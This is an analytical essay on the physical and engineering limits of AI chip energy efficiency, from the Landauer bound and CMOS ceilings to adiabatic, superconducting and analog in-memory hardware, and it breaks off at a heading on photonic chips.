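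Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". Computers work under constraints that the bound ignores, and nearly every constraint adds heat. For example, two bits that always agree hold only one bit of information between them, but a circuit that erases them separately must release at least the minimum heat for erasing two. A clock adds heat too, because the chip repeats the same physical process every cycle while the statistical pattern of its inputs changes, and engineers can tune a process to waste nothing for only one pattern. Stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of small systems far from equilibrium, gives formulas for this extra heat. It doesn't yet give a total for a whole processor, so Landauer's bound is a valid lower limit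 but a poor estimate of what engineers can achieve.

### From erasures to FLOP per joule

Converting the limit into FLOP/J requires the number of bits that one operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that an 8-bit operation loses eight bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. It rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by ten gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the note's figure of 10¹³ for current chips. That figure overstated the efficiency of 2025 chips, but Rubin comes close to it at 8-bit precision.

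An ordinary circuit erases more than ten bits per multiplication. A simple multiplier works like long multiplication. AND gates multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, and adders sum the columns. Ho and colleagues cite a 4-bit design with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). The same layout at 8 bits needs 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. A full adder usually contains five basic gates and a half adder two, so the 8-bit multiplier has 320 gates. If each gate erases about one bit, a multiplication erases about 320.

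A better design might treat each adder as a single device that loses only the difference in information between its inputs and outputs. The loss is 1.19 bits for a full adder and 0.5 bits for a half adder, which reduces the erasures in the multiplication to about 137 bits. AI chips then add the product to a running total, which erases another 29 to 120 bits if the total is 24 bits long. The average over the multiplication and the addition is roughly 80 to 220 erasures per FLOP.

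This count assumes that zeros and ones are equally likely. Real AI data contain many zeros, which would lower the count. Using FP8 might also lower it, because FP8 multipliers handle shorter numbers, though they need extra circuitry for exponents and rounding. Control logic and memory would raise it. Still, Forethought's figure is probably about ten times too low for ordinary logic. To get down to ten erasures, a circuit would have to run its intermediate steps backwards instead of discarding their results. That is a form of reversible computing, although Forethought presents the figure as a limit for computers that aren't reversible.

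| Assumption | Erasures per FLOP | Heat per erasure | FLOP/J | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | 10 | kT ln 2 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| Ordinary 8-bit circuit | 80–220 | kT ln 2 | 1.6–4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.2–5.6 |
| Ordinary 8-bit circuit, one thermal error per chip per year | 80–220 | 64 kT | 1.7–4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2–3.7 |

The last row assumes that each erasure turns the full 64 kT into heat. It leaves out the energy lost in wires and through leakage, which lowers the ceiling for present chips further.

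### Quantum limits on speed

Two other physical limits often appear alongside Landauer's. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant, or 6 × 10³³ per second for each joule. Bremermann's limit follows from similar reasoning about the total energy of a piece of matter, mc², and is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram.

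Both limit how fast a system can compute with the energy it contains. The system doesn't have to use up that energy, so they set no maximum on FLOP/J. Current chips also run far slower than these limits allow. A bit with an energy of only kT at room temperature could change state 25 trillion times a second, over 10,000 times the H100's clock rate.

### Bits learned per joule

FLOP/J does not measure task efficiency, the useful output per joule. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measuring, per joule, how many bits of structure a system learns about its environment and how many bits of control it can exert over that environment. The paper shows that learning cannot exceed 1/(kT ln 2), or 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, if the system reuses its memory and the energy total includes the energy used to clear that memory.

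Without that condition, there is no upper limit. Takahashi and Hayashi describe a machine that starts with a supply of blank memory and copies data into it reversibly, gaining information while releasing as little heat as one likes. The blank memory is a hidden resource, because preparing it took energy.

The paper illustrates the learning measure with two language models from the Pythia family, which have 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, and it could compress a billion tokens of text by an extra 450 million bits. That is about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. At the paper's assumed efficiency of 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J, about nine of those orders of magnitude come from the energy used per operation, and the other twelve come from the roughly two trillion operations behind each bit gained.

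The split is only illustrative, because the result depends on how much text one chooses to compress. Ten billion tokens would have given 1 bit per joule. The paper gives a thermodynamic ceiling for one kind of task efficiency, but it adds no physical limit beyond Landauer's.

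## How much more efficient can today's kind of chip become?

Almost all chips use CMOS, a transistor technology that needs far more energy than the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could eventually reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 4-bit precision. That is roughly 200 times better than an H100, after an adjustment for precision, and 240 to 310 times better than Rubin. If efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year, chips will reach that efficiency in about 16 years. But the estimate assumes lower voltages and shorter wires than chipmakers plan for the late 2030s, and it leaves out most of the energy that memory uses.

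### Where a chip's energy goes

The energies involved are very small fractions of a joule. A picojoule (pJ) is 10⁻¹² joules, a femtojoule (fJ) is a thousandth of that, and an attojoule (aJ) is a thousandth of a femtojoule.

Most of a chip's energy goes into charging and discharging capacitors, which include the wires and each transistor's gate (its control terminal). Charging a capacitor to the supply voltage and draining it again turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage.

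*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) calculates a gate capacitance of about 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads for a state-of-the-art transistor. At 0.7 volts, switching it once takes about 30 attojoules (aJ), or up to 50 aJ with stray capacitance.

Wires have a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ farads per micrometre. At 0.7 volts, each micrometre therefore takes about 100 aJ to charge, as much as two or three transistor switches. Shrinking has greatly reduced the energy needed to switch a transistor, but the energy needed for a given length of wire has stayed about the same because thinner wires also sit closer together. In the 1990s, the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* calculated that at 100-nanometre dimensions a one-millimetre wire would take about 1,200 times as much energy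 as the smallest transistor. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that transistors and wires now each account for up to half of the energy used.

Leakage through switched-off transistors once threatened to overtake both. According to Ho and colleagues, it rose from 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamps, as some older designs do, the chip would waste 520 watts before doing any work. In the 2010s chipmakers adopted FinFETs, whose gates wrap around three sides of the channel and shut it off more completely. With the best low-leakage FinFETs that the paper cites, the waste would be about 0.01 watts. (Real chips leak more than this, because the fastest transistors are also leakier.)

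Moving data uses the most energy. These typical values come from Ho and colleagues, except the first row, which is from Mamaluy and colleagues.

| Event | Energy |
| --- | --- |
| Switching one advanced transistor | 0.03–0.05 fJ |
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 fJ |
| Moving one bit across a chip | about 600 fJ |
| Moving one bit between chips | 1,000–10,000 fJ |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 fJ |

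A computer's main memory, DRAM, is on separate chips from the processor. Reading a 16-bit number from it takes about 80 pJ, over 500 times as much energy as an operation on that number. Processors therefore keep data they will need again in SRAM, a smaller memory on the same chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that SRAM uses about a hundredth as much energy per byte as DRAM.

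DRAM reads matter less the more often a chip reuses each number it reads. In training, a chip can read a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens. When it generates an answer for a single user, it reads each parameter again for every token and performs only two operations with it. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that memory traffic often dominates a GPU's energy use in such cases. Purpose-built hardware has the same problem. The robot-control chip proposed in *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses only 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but DRAM reads still take 51% of its energy.

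NVIDIA lists the memory bandwidth of Rubin, a data-centre GPU, as 19.2 terabytes per second. At 5 pJ per bit, reading at that rate would take 770 watts, or 33–43% of the GPU's rated power. Newer memory uses somewhat less energy per bit, so the true share is probably lower.

Moving data between processors also takes a lot of energy. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared moving data within Cerebras's CS-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with moving it between H100s. Measured by the rise in power above idle, the wafer used up to 74,433 times less energy per byte. The typical energy figures in the table imply a factor of only 2 to 17, so most of the difference probably comes from other circuits that GPUs activate during a transfer. The advantage applies only to models that fit on one wafer.

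### Why voltage can't fall freely

Switching energy depends on the square of the supply voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.35 volts would cut the energy by a factor of four. Random thermal motion makes this difficult. A transistor's gate raises or lowers an energy barrier, and only electrons with enough thermal energy get over it. Their number falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. Changing the current tenfold therefore requires changing the gate voltage by at least (kT/q) × ln 10, where q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature this is 60 millivolts, and no change of material or shape can lower it in a transistor that works this way.

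A supply voltage V can thus make the "on" current at most 10^(V / 60 mV) times the "off" current. This limit is 10,000 at 0.24 volts, below 50 at 0.1 volts, and 4 at 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for a NOT gate. Ho and colleagues expect that at such a small ratio, the extra circuitry for correcting errors would cancel the energy savings.

The voltage that uses the least energy is well above the minimum. Circuits slow down sharply as the supply voltage approaches the transistors' threshold voltage, so every transistor leaks for longer during each operation. Below a certain voltage, the extra leakage outweighs the saving in switching energy. Ho and colleagues cite studies that place this voltage near 0.2 volts for a multiplier and several similar circuits. They also cite another study's argument that practical chips need 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 volts keep leakage down and 0.3 volts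 deliver enough current.

Progress towards these voltages has been slow. In the 1990s, when chips used about 3 volts, the National Academies' analysis found that 1 volt was a good compromise for many designs. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts. The journalist Dave Lammers reports that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, designed its 2-nanometre transistors to perform especially well below 0.6 volts. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* calls for a new kind of transistor that works below 0.3 volts at an acceptable speed. Going from 0.7 to 0.3 volts would cut switching energy by a factor of 5.4, but the paper predicts that this will require major breakthroughs in materials and manufacturing.

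Buyers also have little reason to accept slower chips. Ho and colleagues put the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000 and calculate that it uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Replacing one fast chip with two slow ones would cost another $30,000 and save less than $3,000. The trade looks better to an operator who can't buy more power.

### A ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimate the lowest energy at which a CMOS chip could perform a 4-bit operation. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

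> energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × V²)

They chose a range for each input:

- For the energy per switch, they multiplied the Landauer limit by 10 to 100 for reliability and compared the result with published estimates.
- For the number of switches, they started from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors. If a tenth of these switch in each operation, the total is 30. The high value, 3,000, assumes that they all switch and that control circuits multiply the total by ten. The H100 has roughly that much overhead, with 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle.
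- They assumed one wire per switch. To estimate present wire length, they attributed all of the H100's 700 watts to wires, which gave 240 nanometres per switch, or five times the spacing between neighbouring gates. They then applied the same multiple to future spacings of 2.5 to 38 nanometres.
- For capacitance, the high value is today's, and the low value is a tenth of it.
- For voltage, the low value of 0.1 excludes the theoretical minimum, which they consider unrealistic. The high value of 0.6 is an industry forecast.

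| Input | Low | High | Middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch (J) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre (F) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Wire length (nm) | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| Wires per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The middle values are geometric means, halfway between low and high on a logarithmic scale. With these values, switching takes 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300, or 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Wires take about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which corresponds to 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. (The paper's stated range for wires alone is 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but its inputs multiply out to 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹.)

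The paper's own central figure, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, is about half as high because it comes from a simulation that draws each input at random from its range. The total energy is the sum of two parts, so a high draw for either part can raise it a great deal, but a low draw can save no more than that part's share. Suppose each part is equally likely to be ten times its middle value or a tenth of it. If each middle value is one unit, the four possible totals are 20, 10.1, 10.1 and 0.2. Their geometric mean is 4.5, compared with 2 when both parts have their middle values. The actual simulation has a smaller spread than this example.

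The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so roughly two-thirds of the results lie between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, Ho and colleagues divide the ceiling by 16, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². They summarize the room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency grew 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the ceiling in 16 years, around 2038. Raising or lowering the ceiling by a factor of five would move that date by about five years.

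### How far 2026 chips are from the ceiling

Dividing by 16 assumes that energy falls with the square of the number of bits. A simple multiplier does follow that rule, because it combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Whole chips generally gain less. Halving the precision only doubles the operations per joule on the H100, the B200 and Microsoft's *Maia 200*, which performs 10 quadrillion FLOP/s at 4 bits and 5 quadrillion at 8 bits on 750 watts.

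One reason is that the running total stays at high precision. Adding to a 24-bit total takes 24 full adders. Ho and colleagues count 28 transistors per full adder, which gives 672 transistors, almost twice as many as the 368 in their unoptimised 4-bit multiplier.

Rubin gains a factor of 4.4 from 16 to 8 bits, slightly more than the rule predicts, but this reflects how NVIDIA divided the silicon. From 8 to 4 bits, it gains only a factor of two.

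The table shows the ceiling at each precision divided by the efficiency that datasheets imply for dense arithmetic. The 4-bit column needs no conversion, so it is the most direct comparison.

| Chip | 16-bit gap | 8-bit gap | 4-bit gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 210 | 420 | no 4-bit format |
| B200 | 130 | 260 | 520 |
| Maia 200 | not listed | 180 | 350 |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 130 | 120 | 240 |
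| Rubin at 2,300 W | 170 | 150 | 310 |

Although Rubin is the better chip, its 4-bit gap is larger than the factor of 207 that Ho and colleagues gave for the H100, because the squared rule makes the 16-bit ceiling so low. At 8 bits, the gap shrank from a factor of 420 to between 120 and 150 in four years. If efficiency grew 40% a year from Rubin's level, closing the 8-bit or 4-bit gap would take 14 to 17 years. At 30% a year, it would take 18 to 22.

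*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives a much lower ceiling on efficiency, based on a CMOS energy floor "typically estimated around 100 fJ/operation". That floor would allow only 10¹³ FLOP/J, but Rubin already uses just 51 to 66 fJ per 4-bit operation at peak speed. One of the two sources the paper cites is Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate is 0.2 fJ at 4 bits and 3.4 fJ at 16 bits. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic now uses close to 100 fJ per operation, so 100 fJ can't be a general floor.

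### How realistic the assumptions are

With present-day values of 300 switches per operation, 31 aJ per transistor and 240 nanometres of wire at 0.7 volts, the model gives about 16 fJ per operation. Rubin uses three to four times as much. If 300 switches is about right, the model covers a quarter to a third of the chip's energy use, and memory, clocks and control circuits presumably account for much of the rest.

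The next table compares today's values with industry forecasts from the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which Ho and colleagues used for their least optimistic values.

| Input | Today | Roadmap for 2037 | Middle value in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |
| Wire length per switch | 240 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | unchanged | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |

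With the roadmap's values, the energy per wire falls by a factor of only 1.7. The model's middle values require it to fall by a factor of about 130: eight from voltage, five from length and three from capacitance. Capacitance may be the hardest of these to reduce. Replacing the glass-like insulator between wires with empty space would cut it by at most a factor of four, and Ho and colleagues note that better insulators are often too brittle for manufacturing.

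The model's middle value for the energy of a transistor switch is 0.17 aJ, about 1/200 of the present level and below the 0.4 aJ that Mamaluy and colleagues consider necessary for reliable logic. Using 0.4 aJ instead would lower the hand-calculated ceiling from 9.3 × 10¹⁵ to 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

A more serious problem is that the model's lowest voltages are inconsistent with its assumption that leakage is negligible. Ho and colleagues leave leakage out because future FinFETs might leak 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ amps or less. At 0.1 volts, such a transistor's "on" current would be at most about 50 times its leakage current. Charging even a 49-nanometre wire would then take microseconds, thousands of times longer than an H100 clock cycle. Faster transistors would leak more, and Ho and colleagues themselves recommend modelling leakage properly at low voltages.

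The figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J is best read as a ceiling for arithmetic alone, because the model considers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Its largest omission is off-chip memory. At full speed, Rubin can perform about 230 4-bit operations for every bit it reads from memory. If reading a bit takes 5 pJ, memory adds 22 fJ to each operation. This would limit efficiency to 4.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, two to three times Rubin's peak, even if arithmetic used no energy. Memory ten times as efficient would raise the limit to 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, a tenth of the ceiling for arithmetic. Training can perform more operations for each bit it reads, which reduces the memory energy per operation, but generating text for a few users at a time performs far fewer.

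### What chipmakers plan

The Belgian research institute imec publishes a roadmap that much of the industry follows. It expects the spacing between gates to fall from 48 nanometres to 42 by about 2030, stay there until the mid-2030s, and reach 39 by 2038 (Tom's Hardware, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). Chipmakers would still fit more transistors into each square millimetre, mainly by stacking the two types of transistor in CMOS one on top of the other from about 2033. The area of a basic logic cell would fall by a factor of 3.2. If wire length falls with the square root of area, wires would become 1.8 times shorter, whereas the model's middle value requires them to become five times shorter.

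Nenni (2025), in *TSMC's Push for Energy-Efficient AI*, reports that each of TSMC's manufacturing processes uses about 30% less power than the one before. From the 7-nanometre process to A14, due around 2028, efficiency rises by a factor of 4.2. Imec's roadmap has six steps between Rubin's 3-nanometre process and 2038. If every step saved 30%, efficiency would rise by a factor of 8.5. That may be optimistic, because Hiramoto and Wakabayashi, in *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, find that improvements in speed and switching energy have already slowed. For efficiency to grow 40% a year over the same 12 years, it would have to rise by a factor of 57, so chip design, packaging and lower precision would have to provide the remaining factor of almost seven.

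The US Department of Energy has a more ambitious goal. *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024) is a draft plan to double the efficiency of microelectronics every two years, for a thousandfold gain over two decades. That is at the upper end of Ho and colleagues' range for CMOS. According to the plan, which includes software and new kinds of device, no single technology can achieve this gain.

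Backside power delivery is one of several ways to make chips more efficient without giving up CMOS. On most chips, power lines and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. Moving the power lines underneath shortens them and makes room for signals. Nenni reports that TSMC expects this one-time change to cut power use by 15–20% in its A16 process, which it scheduled for late 2026.

Stacking chips can save more energy. Most AI processors sit next to their memory on a shared base, and data travels sideways between them. Placing one chip directly on top of another replaces millimetres of wire with much shorter vertical connections. TSMC says this makes the links 6.7 times as energy-efficient, although its stacks cover only about a ninth of the area that side-by-side packages can. HBM, the stacked DRAM in AI accelerators, is also becoming more efficient. TSMC says HBM4 is 1.5 times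 as efficient as HBM3e. It also plans to run a custom chip at the bottom of the stack at 0.75 volts instead of 1.1, which would roughly halve that chip's switching energy.

Stacking makes cooling harder, because more transistors produce heat under each square millimetre of surface. It also does not remove the energy needed to read the memory cells. *Sangam* (2025) proposes memory modules with built-in arithmetic circuits, so data hardly has to travel. Activating and reading DRAM still takes 80–95% of the design's energy, and computation and communication take the rest.

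Optical links save energy over longer distances. An electrical signal has to charge the whole length of a wire, whereas an optical link uses most of its energy to convert the signal into light and back. TSMC expects optics inside the processor's package to be 5 to 10 times as efficient as today's plug-in modules. But in Emberson and Cottier's breakdown of a GB200 data centre, all the equipment between servers uses 9% of the power. Even if all of it became ten times as efficient, the site's power use would fall by about 8%.

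Gains like these don't multiply, because each applies to a different part of the energy. If a chip used half its energy for arithmetic and half for moving data, making the arithmetic 4.2 times as efficient and the data movement 6.7 times as efficient would make the whole chip 5.2 times as efficient, not 28 times, the product of the two gains.

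## Could other kinds of hardware use less energy?

Several kinds of hardware could in principle use far less energy per operation than ordinary CMOS, but none has yet used less energy than a current accelerator on a large AI model when all its supporting equipment is counted. The biggest published gains come from single devices and simulations. Gains in working chips are much smaller because clock generators, refrigerators and signal converters also use energy.

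### Adiabatic and reversible circuits

An ordinary gate connects a capacitor straight to the full supply voltage. Half of the CV² that this wastes turns into heat during charging, whatever the resistance of the path, and half during discharging. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the supply voltage gradually over a time T. The capacitor nearly keeps pace, so only a small voltage is left to push current through the resistance R:

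1. Moving a charge of CV in a time T takes a steady current of I = CV/T.
2. That current heats the resistance at a rate of I²R.
3. Over the time T, the heat adds up to I²RT, which equals (RC/T) × CV².

A gate loses less energy as heat if its supply voltage rises gradually. When the rise takes a time T much longer than RC, where R is the circuit's resistance and C is its capacitance, the heat is 2RC/T times that from an ordinary gate, so taking twice as long halves the loss. Lowering the voltage just as gradually draws the charge back out of the capacitor, and an oscillating circuit can store the returned energy for the next cycle.

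A chip that runs at half speed and uses half the energy per operation draws a quarter of the power, so two of them do the original work on half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that this approach suits AI, whose work divides easily among many processors. But cutting energy use tenfold this way takes ten times as many chips. At the 2023 price of an H100, the nine extra chips would cost $270,000 and save about $2,700 of electricity over five years.

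Slowing down also stops helping eventually. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a tool for designing adiabatic circuits, gives the energy per cycle of a real circuit as

> energy = (RC/T) × CV² + fixed loss + leakage power × T

As T grows, the first term shrinks and the last term rises. Energy is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(RC × CV² / leakage power). Thornton concludes that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit means little without the circuit's speed.

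Erasing information adds to the fixed loss. Charge can return to the supply only through a conducting path, and a circuit that has discarded the relevant information has no such path. It dumps the charge to ground and loses the full switching energy, which for a single modern transistor is about 10,000 times the Landauer limit. Designers of adiabatic circuits therefore have a practical reason to use reversible logic even when their circuits operate far above that limit.

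Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial simulated adiabatic gates on a commercial process in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026). The largest energy saving over an ordinary gate was a factor of 5.2, for the simplest gate at 100 MHz, about a twentieth of the H100's clock rate. The saving was a factor of 4.9 for a small multiplier and 2.1 for a 4-bit comparator, which has more complicated gates. The adiabatic gates contain 6 to 12 transistors, whereas an ordinary inverter has two.

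Even these gains are probably overstated, for two reasons. First, the comparison assumes that ordinary gates switch in every cycle, as adiabatic gates do, but ordinary gates switch only when their output changes. If they switched in one cycle out of five, the factor of 5.2 would fall to about one. Second, the gains leave out the oscillator's own losses. At 3 GHz and 0.9 volts, the simulated oscillator draws 1.3 milliwatts and can drive about 1,000 gates before its signal degrades noticeably. That is 0.4 fJ per gate per cycle, several times the 0.1 fJ that the simplest gate uses at its best compromise between energy and speed. A better oscillator could reduce this loss, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one cycle to the next.

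The London start-up Vaire has built a working chip, called Ice River, with the oscillator included. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, at 500 MHz. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy actually used, 1.41 is a saving of 29%, which is consistent with the Science News figure.

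Clarke reports in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that these are the company's own results and that they fall short of the 50% its simulations had predicted. However, Vaire had put most of its effort into the oscillator and deliberately kept the logic simple. It also used an old 22-nanometre process. Moving one step to a newer TSMC process saves about as much energy as Ice River did, and designers don't have to make their logic run backwards.

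Vaire's ambitions are much larger. Boing Boing (2025) quotes its co-founder Hannah Earley as hoping for a 4,000-fold improvement over 10 to 15 years, using a mechanical resonator that recovers 99.97% of the energy. Losing 0.03% would cut energy use 3,300-fold if the logic itself wasted none. FirstPrinciples reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

### Superconducting logic

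Superconductors carry current without resistance, but only when very cold. Their equivalent of a transistor is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a barrier thin enough for current to cross. In the most efficient design, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron (AQFP), a small superconducting loop stores each bit in one of two energy wells, much like Landauer's particle. Gradually changing the shape of the wells moves the bit while losing very little energy.

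Takeuchi (2023) reports a superconducting AQFP circuit that dissipated 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction, or 24 kT at its operating temperature of 4.2 kelvin. A modern transistor uses 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch, at least 20,000 times as much.

That comparison leaves out the refrigerator. The second law of thermodynamics sets the least work needed to move heat from a cold place to a warm one, known as the Carnot limit. For each joule removed at 4 kelvin and released at 300, it is

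> (300 − 4) / 4 = 74 joules

A perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules to move one joule of heat from a circuit at 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, so each joule the circuit uses would take 75 joules in total. A junction that uses 24 kT at 4 kelvin would therefore take 24 kT at room temperature, with cooling included. Real refrigerators need over ten times as much energy. MIT's *Zeptojoule Computing* (2026), the abstract of a doctoral defence, uses a figure of about 1,000 watts of cooling per watt of heat. At that rate, each junction takes 1.4 aJ from the wall socket, and its advantage over a transistor falls from a factor of at least 20,000 to between 20 and 35. The developers of the AQFP processor MANA claim a factor of 80 with cooling included, according to eeNews Europe.

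Faster kinds of superconducting logic lose their energy advantage. *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (2019) cites a measurement of 0.626 nanowatts per junction at 6.21 GHz for a rival design called RQL. That is 10⁻¹⁹ joules per cycle, which cooling raises to 100 aJ, more than a transistor needs. The paper also notes that the energy of an AQFP gate doesn't simply follow from the number of junctions, so a factor of 20 to 35 per device may not carry over to a whole processor.

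Cooling also reduces the energy advantage of superconducting memory. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Its developers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips, but this would fall to about a thousand-fold if cooling took 1,000 watts for each watt of heat removed. The estimate is for one bit and excludes the wiring and control circuits that a usable memory would need.

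Size is a harder problem than cooling. MANA, a 4-bit processor, has 21,460 junctions, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Its developers demonstrated MANA's functions at only 100 kHz, although separate execution units reached 2.5 GHz. Manufacturing tolerances may not prevent much larger chips. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025) calculates that a chip with a billion AQFPs, far more than anyone has built, would have a negligible error rate if manufacturers could control junction currents to within about 1% and inductors to within 5%.

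AQFP circuits also take a long time to produce a result, because each bit has to settle before the next gate can use it. Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026) propose a faster design in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*. Their simulated circuit holds two bits in four wells and performs a NAND, a gate from which engineers can build any logic. For two of the four inputs, the circuit briefly removes the barrier between the wells. The state swings to the opposite well, and the circuit raises the barrier again to catch it there. The two states overlap halfway but remain distinct because they are moving in opposite directions.

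| Simulated NAND | Energy | Relative speed | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum, fast | about 30 kT | 6 | 2 in 10 million |
| No momentum, similar energy | about 30 kT | 1 | about 100 times as many |
| No momentum, matched speed | 108 kT | 6 | 13% |

A slower version used 16 kT, with 30 errors in 10 million runs. These energies are close to what AQFP circuits have already achieved per junction, so the main gain is speed. Reliability is far below what ordinary logic needs. A billion gates with the lower error rate would make around 200 mistakes per cycle. Neural networks can tolerate some errors in their arithmetic, but a processor's control circuits can't.

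### Analog arrays that compute in memory

An analog in-memory chip stores each parameter of a model as the electrical conductance of a memory cell in a grid. The voltage on each row represents an input, and by Ohm's law the current through each cell is its conductance times that voltage. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in one wire, so the total current in that wire is a sum of products. The grid can therefore multiply a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving any parameters.

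The result then has to be converted back to digital form before most other steps of a neural network can use it. Converters use a lot of energy because they have to be precise. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels a converter must distinguish, so the noise must be halved. If the noise is thermal, halving it requires a capacitor four times as large and therefore about four times the energy.

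Larger arrays spread each conversion over more multiplications, but doubling the number of rows also doubles the largest possible sum, so full precision requires another bit. The conversion then takes four times the energy for only twice as many multiplications. Designers therefore round the sum and accept some error.

IBM's research chip HERMES uses about four times as much energy per operation in its more accurate mode. It has 64 arrays of phase-change memory, which uses a glassy material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. Katti and colleagues list the chip's efficiency as 2.5 × 10¹² operations per joule when it reads each result in four phases for accuracy, and 9.8 × 10¹² when it reads each result in one.

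They compare this with 5.65 × 10¹² for the H100, but that figure uses the H100's sparse 8-bit speed. The dense figure is 2.8 × 10¹², so HERMES is 0.9 to 3.4 times as efficient as an H100. It is 0.3 to 1.3 times as efficient as Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic. These peak figures come from chip papers and datasheets rather than a shared test, and the GPUs' power includes large external memories that HERMES lacks.

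In-memory chips compare better with GPUs on tasks where GPUs spend most of their energy on memory, such as generating text for one user. Reading an 8-bit parameter from DRAM takes about 40 pJ, or 20 pJ for each of the two operations that use it. HERMES takes 0.1 to 0.4 pJ per operation, which is 50 to 200 times less. But when a GPU serves 100 users at once, it can use each parameter it reads for 100 times as many operations, and most of the difference disappears.

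The array must also hold the whole model. A HERMES chip holds about four million parameters, so storing Beam's 501 billion would take about 120,000 chips. Katti and colleagues consider low storage density and variation between memory cells the main obstacles for HERMES, and converter energy a secondary one.

Some proposed designs store parameters as charge in a cell of two transistors and one capacitor. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that such designs could bring the energy of a multiply-and-add within a target range of 1 to 100 fJ, because a few movements of charge replace thousands of transistor switches. The estimate covers the cell but not the converters. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic already falls within that range at peak speed.

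### Photonic chips

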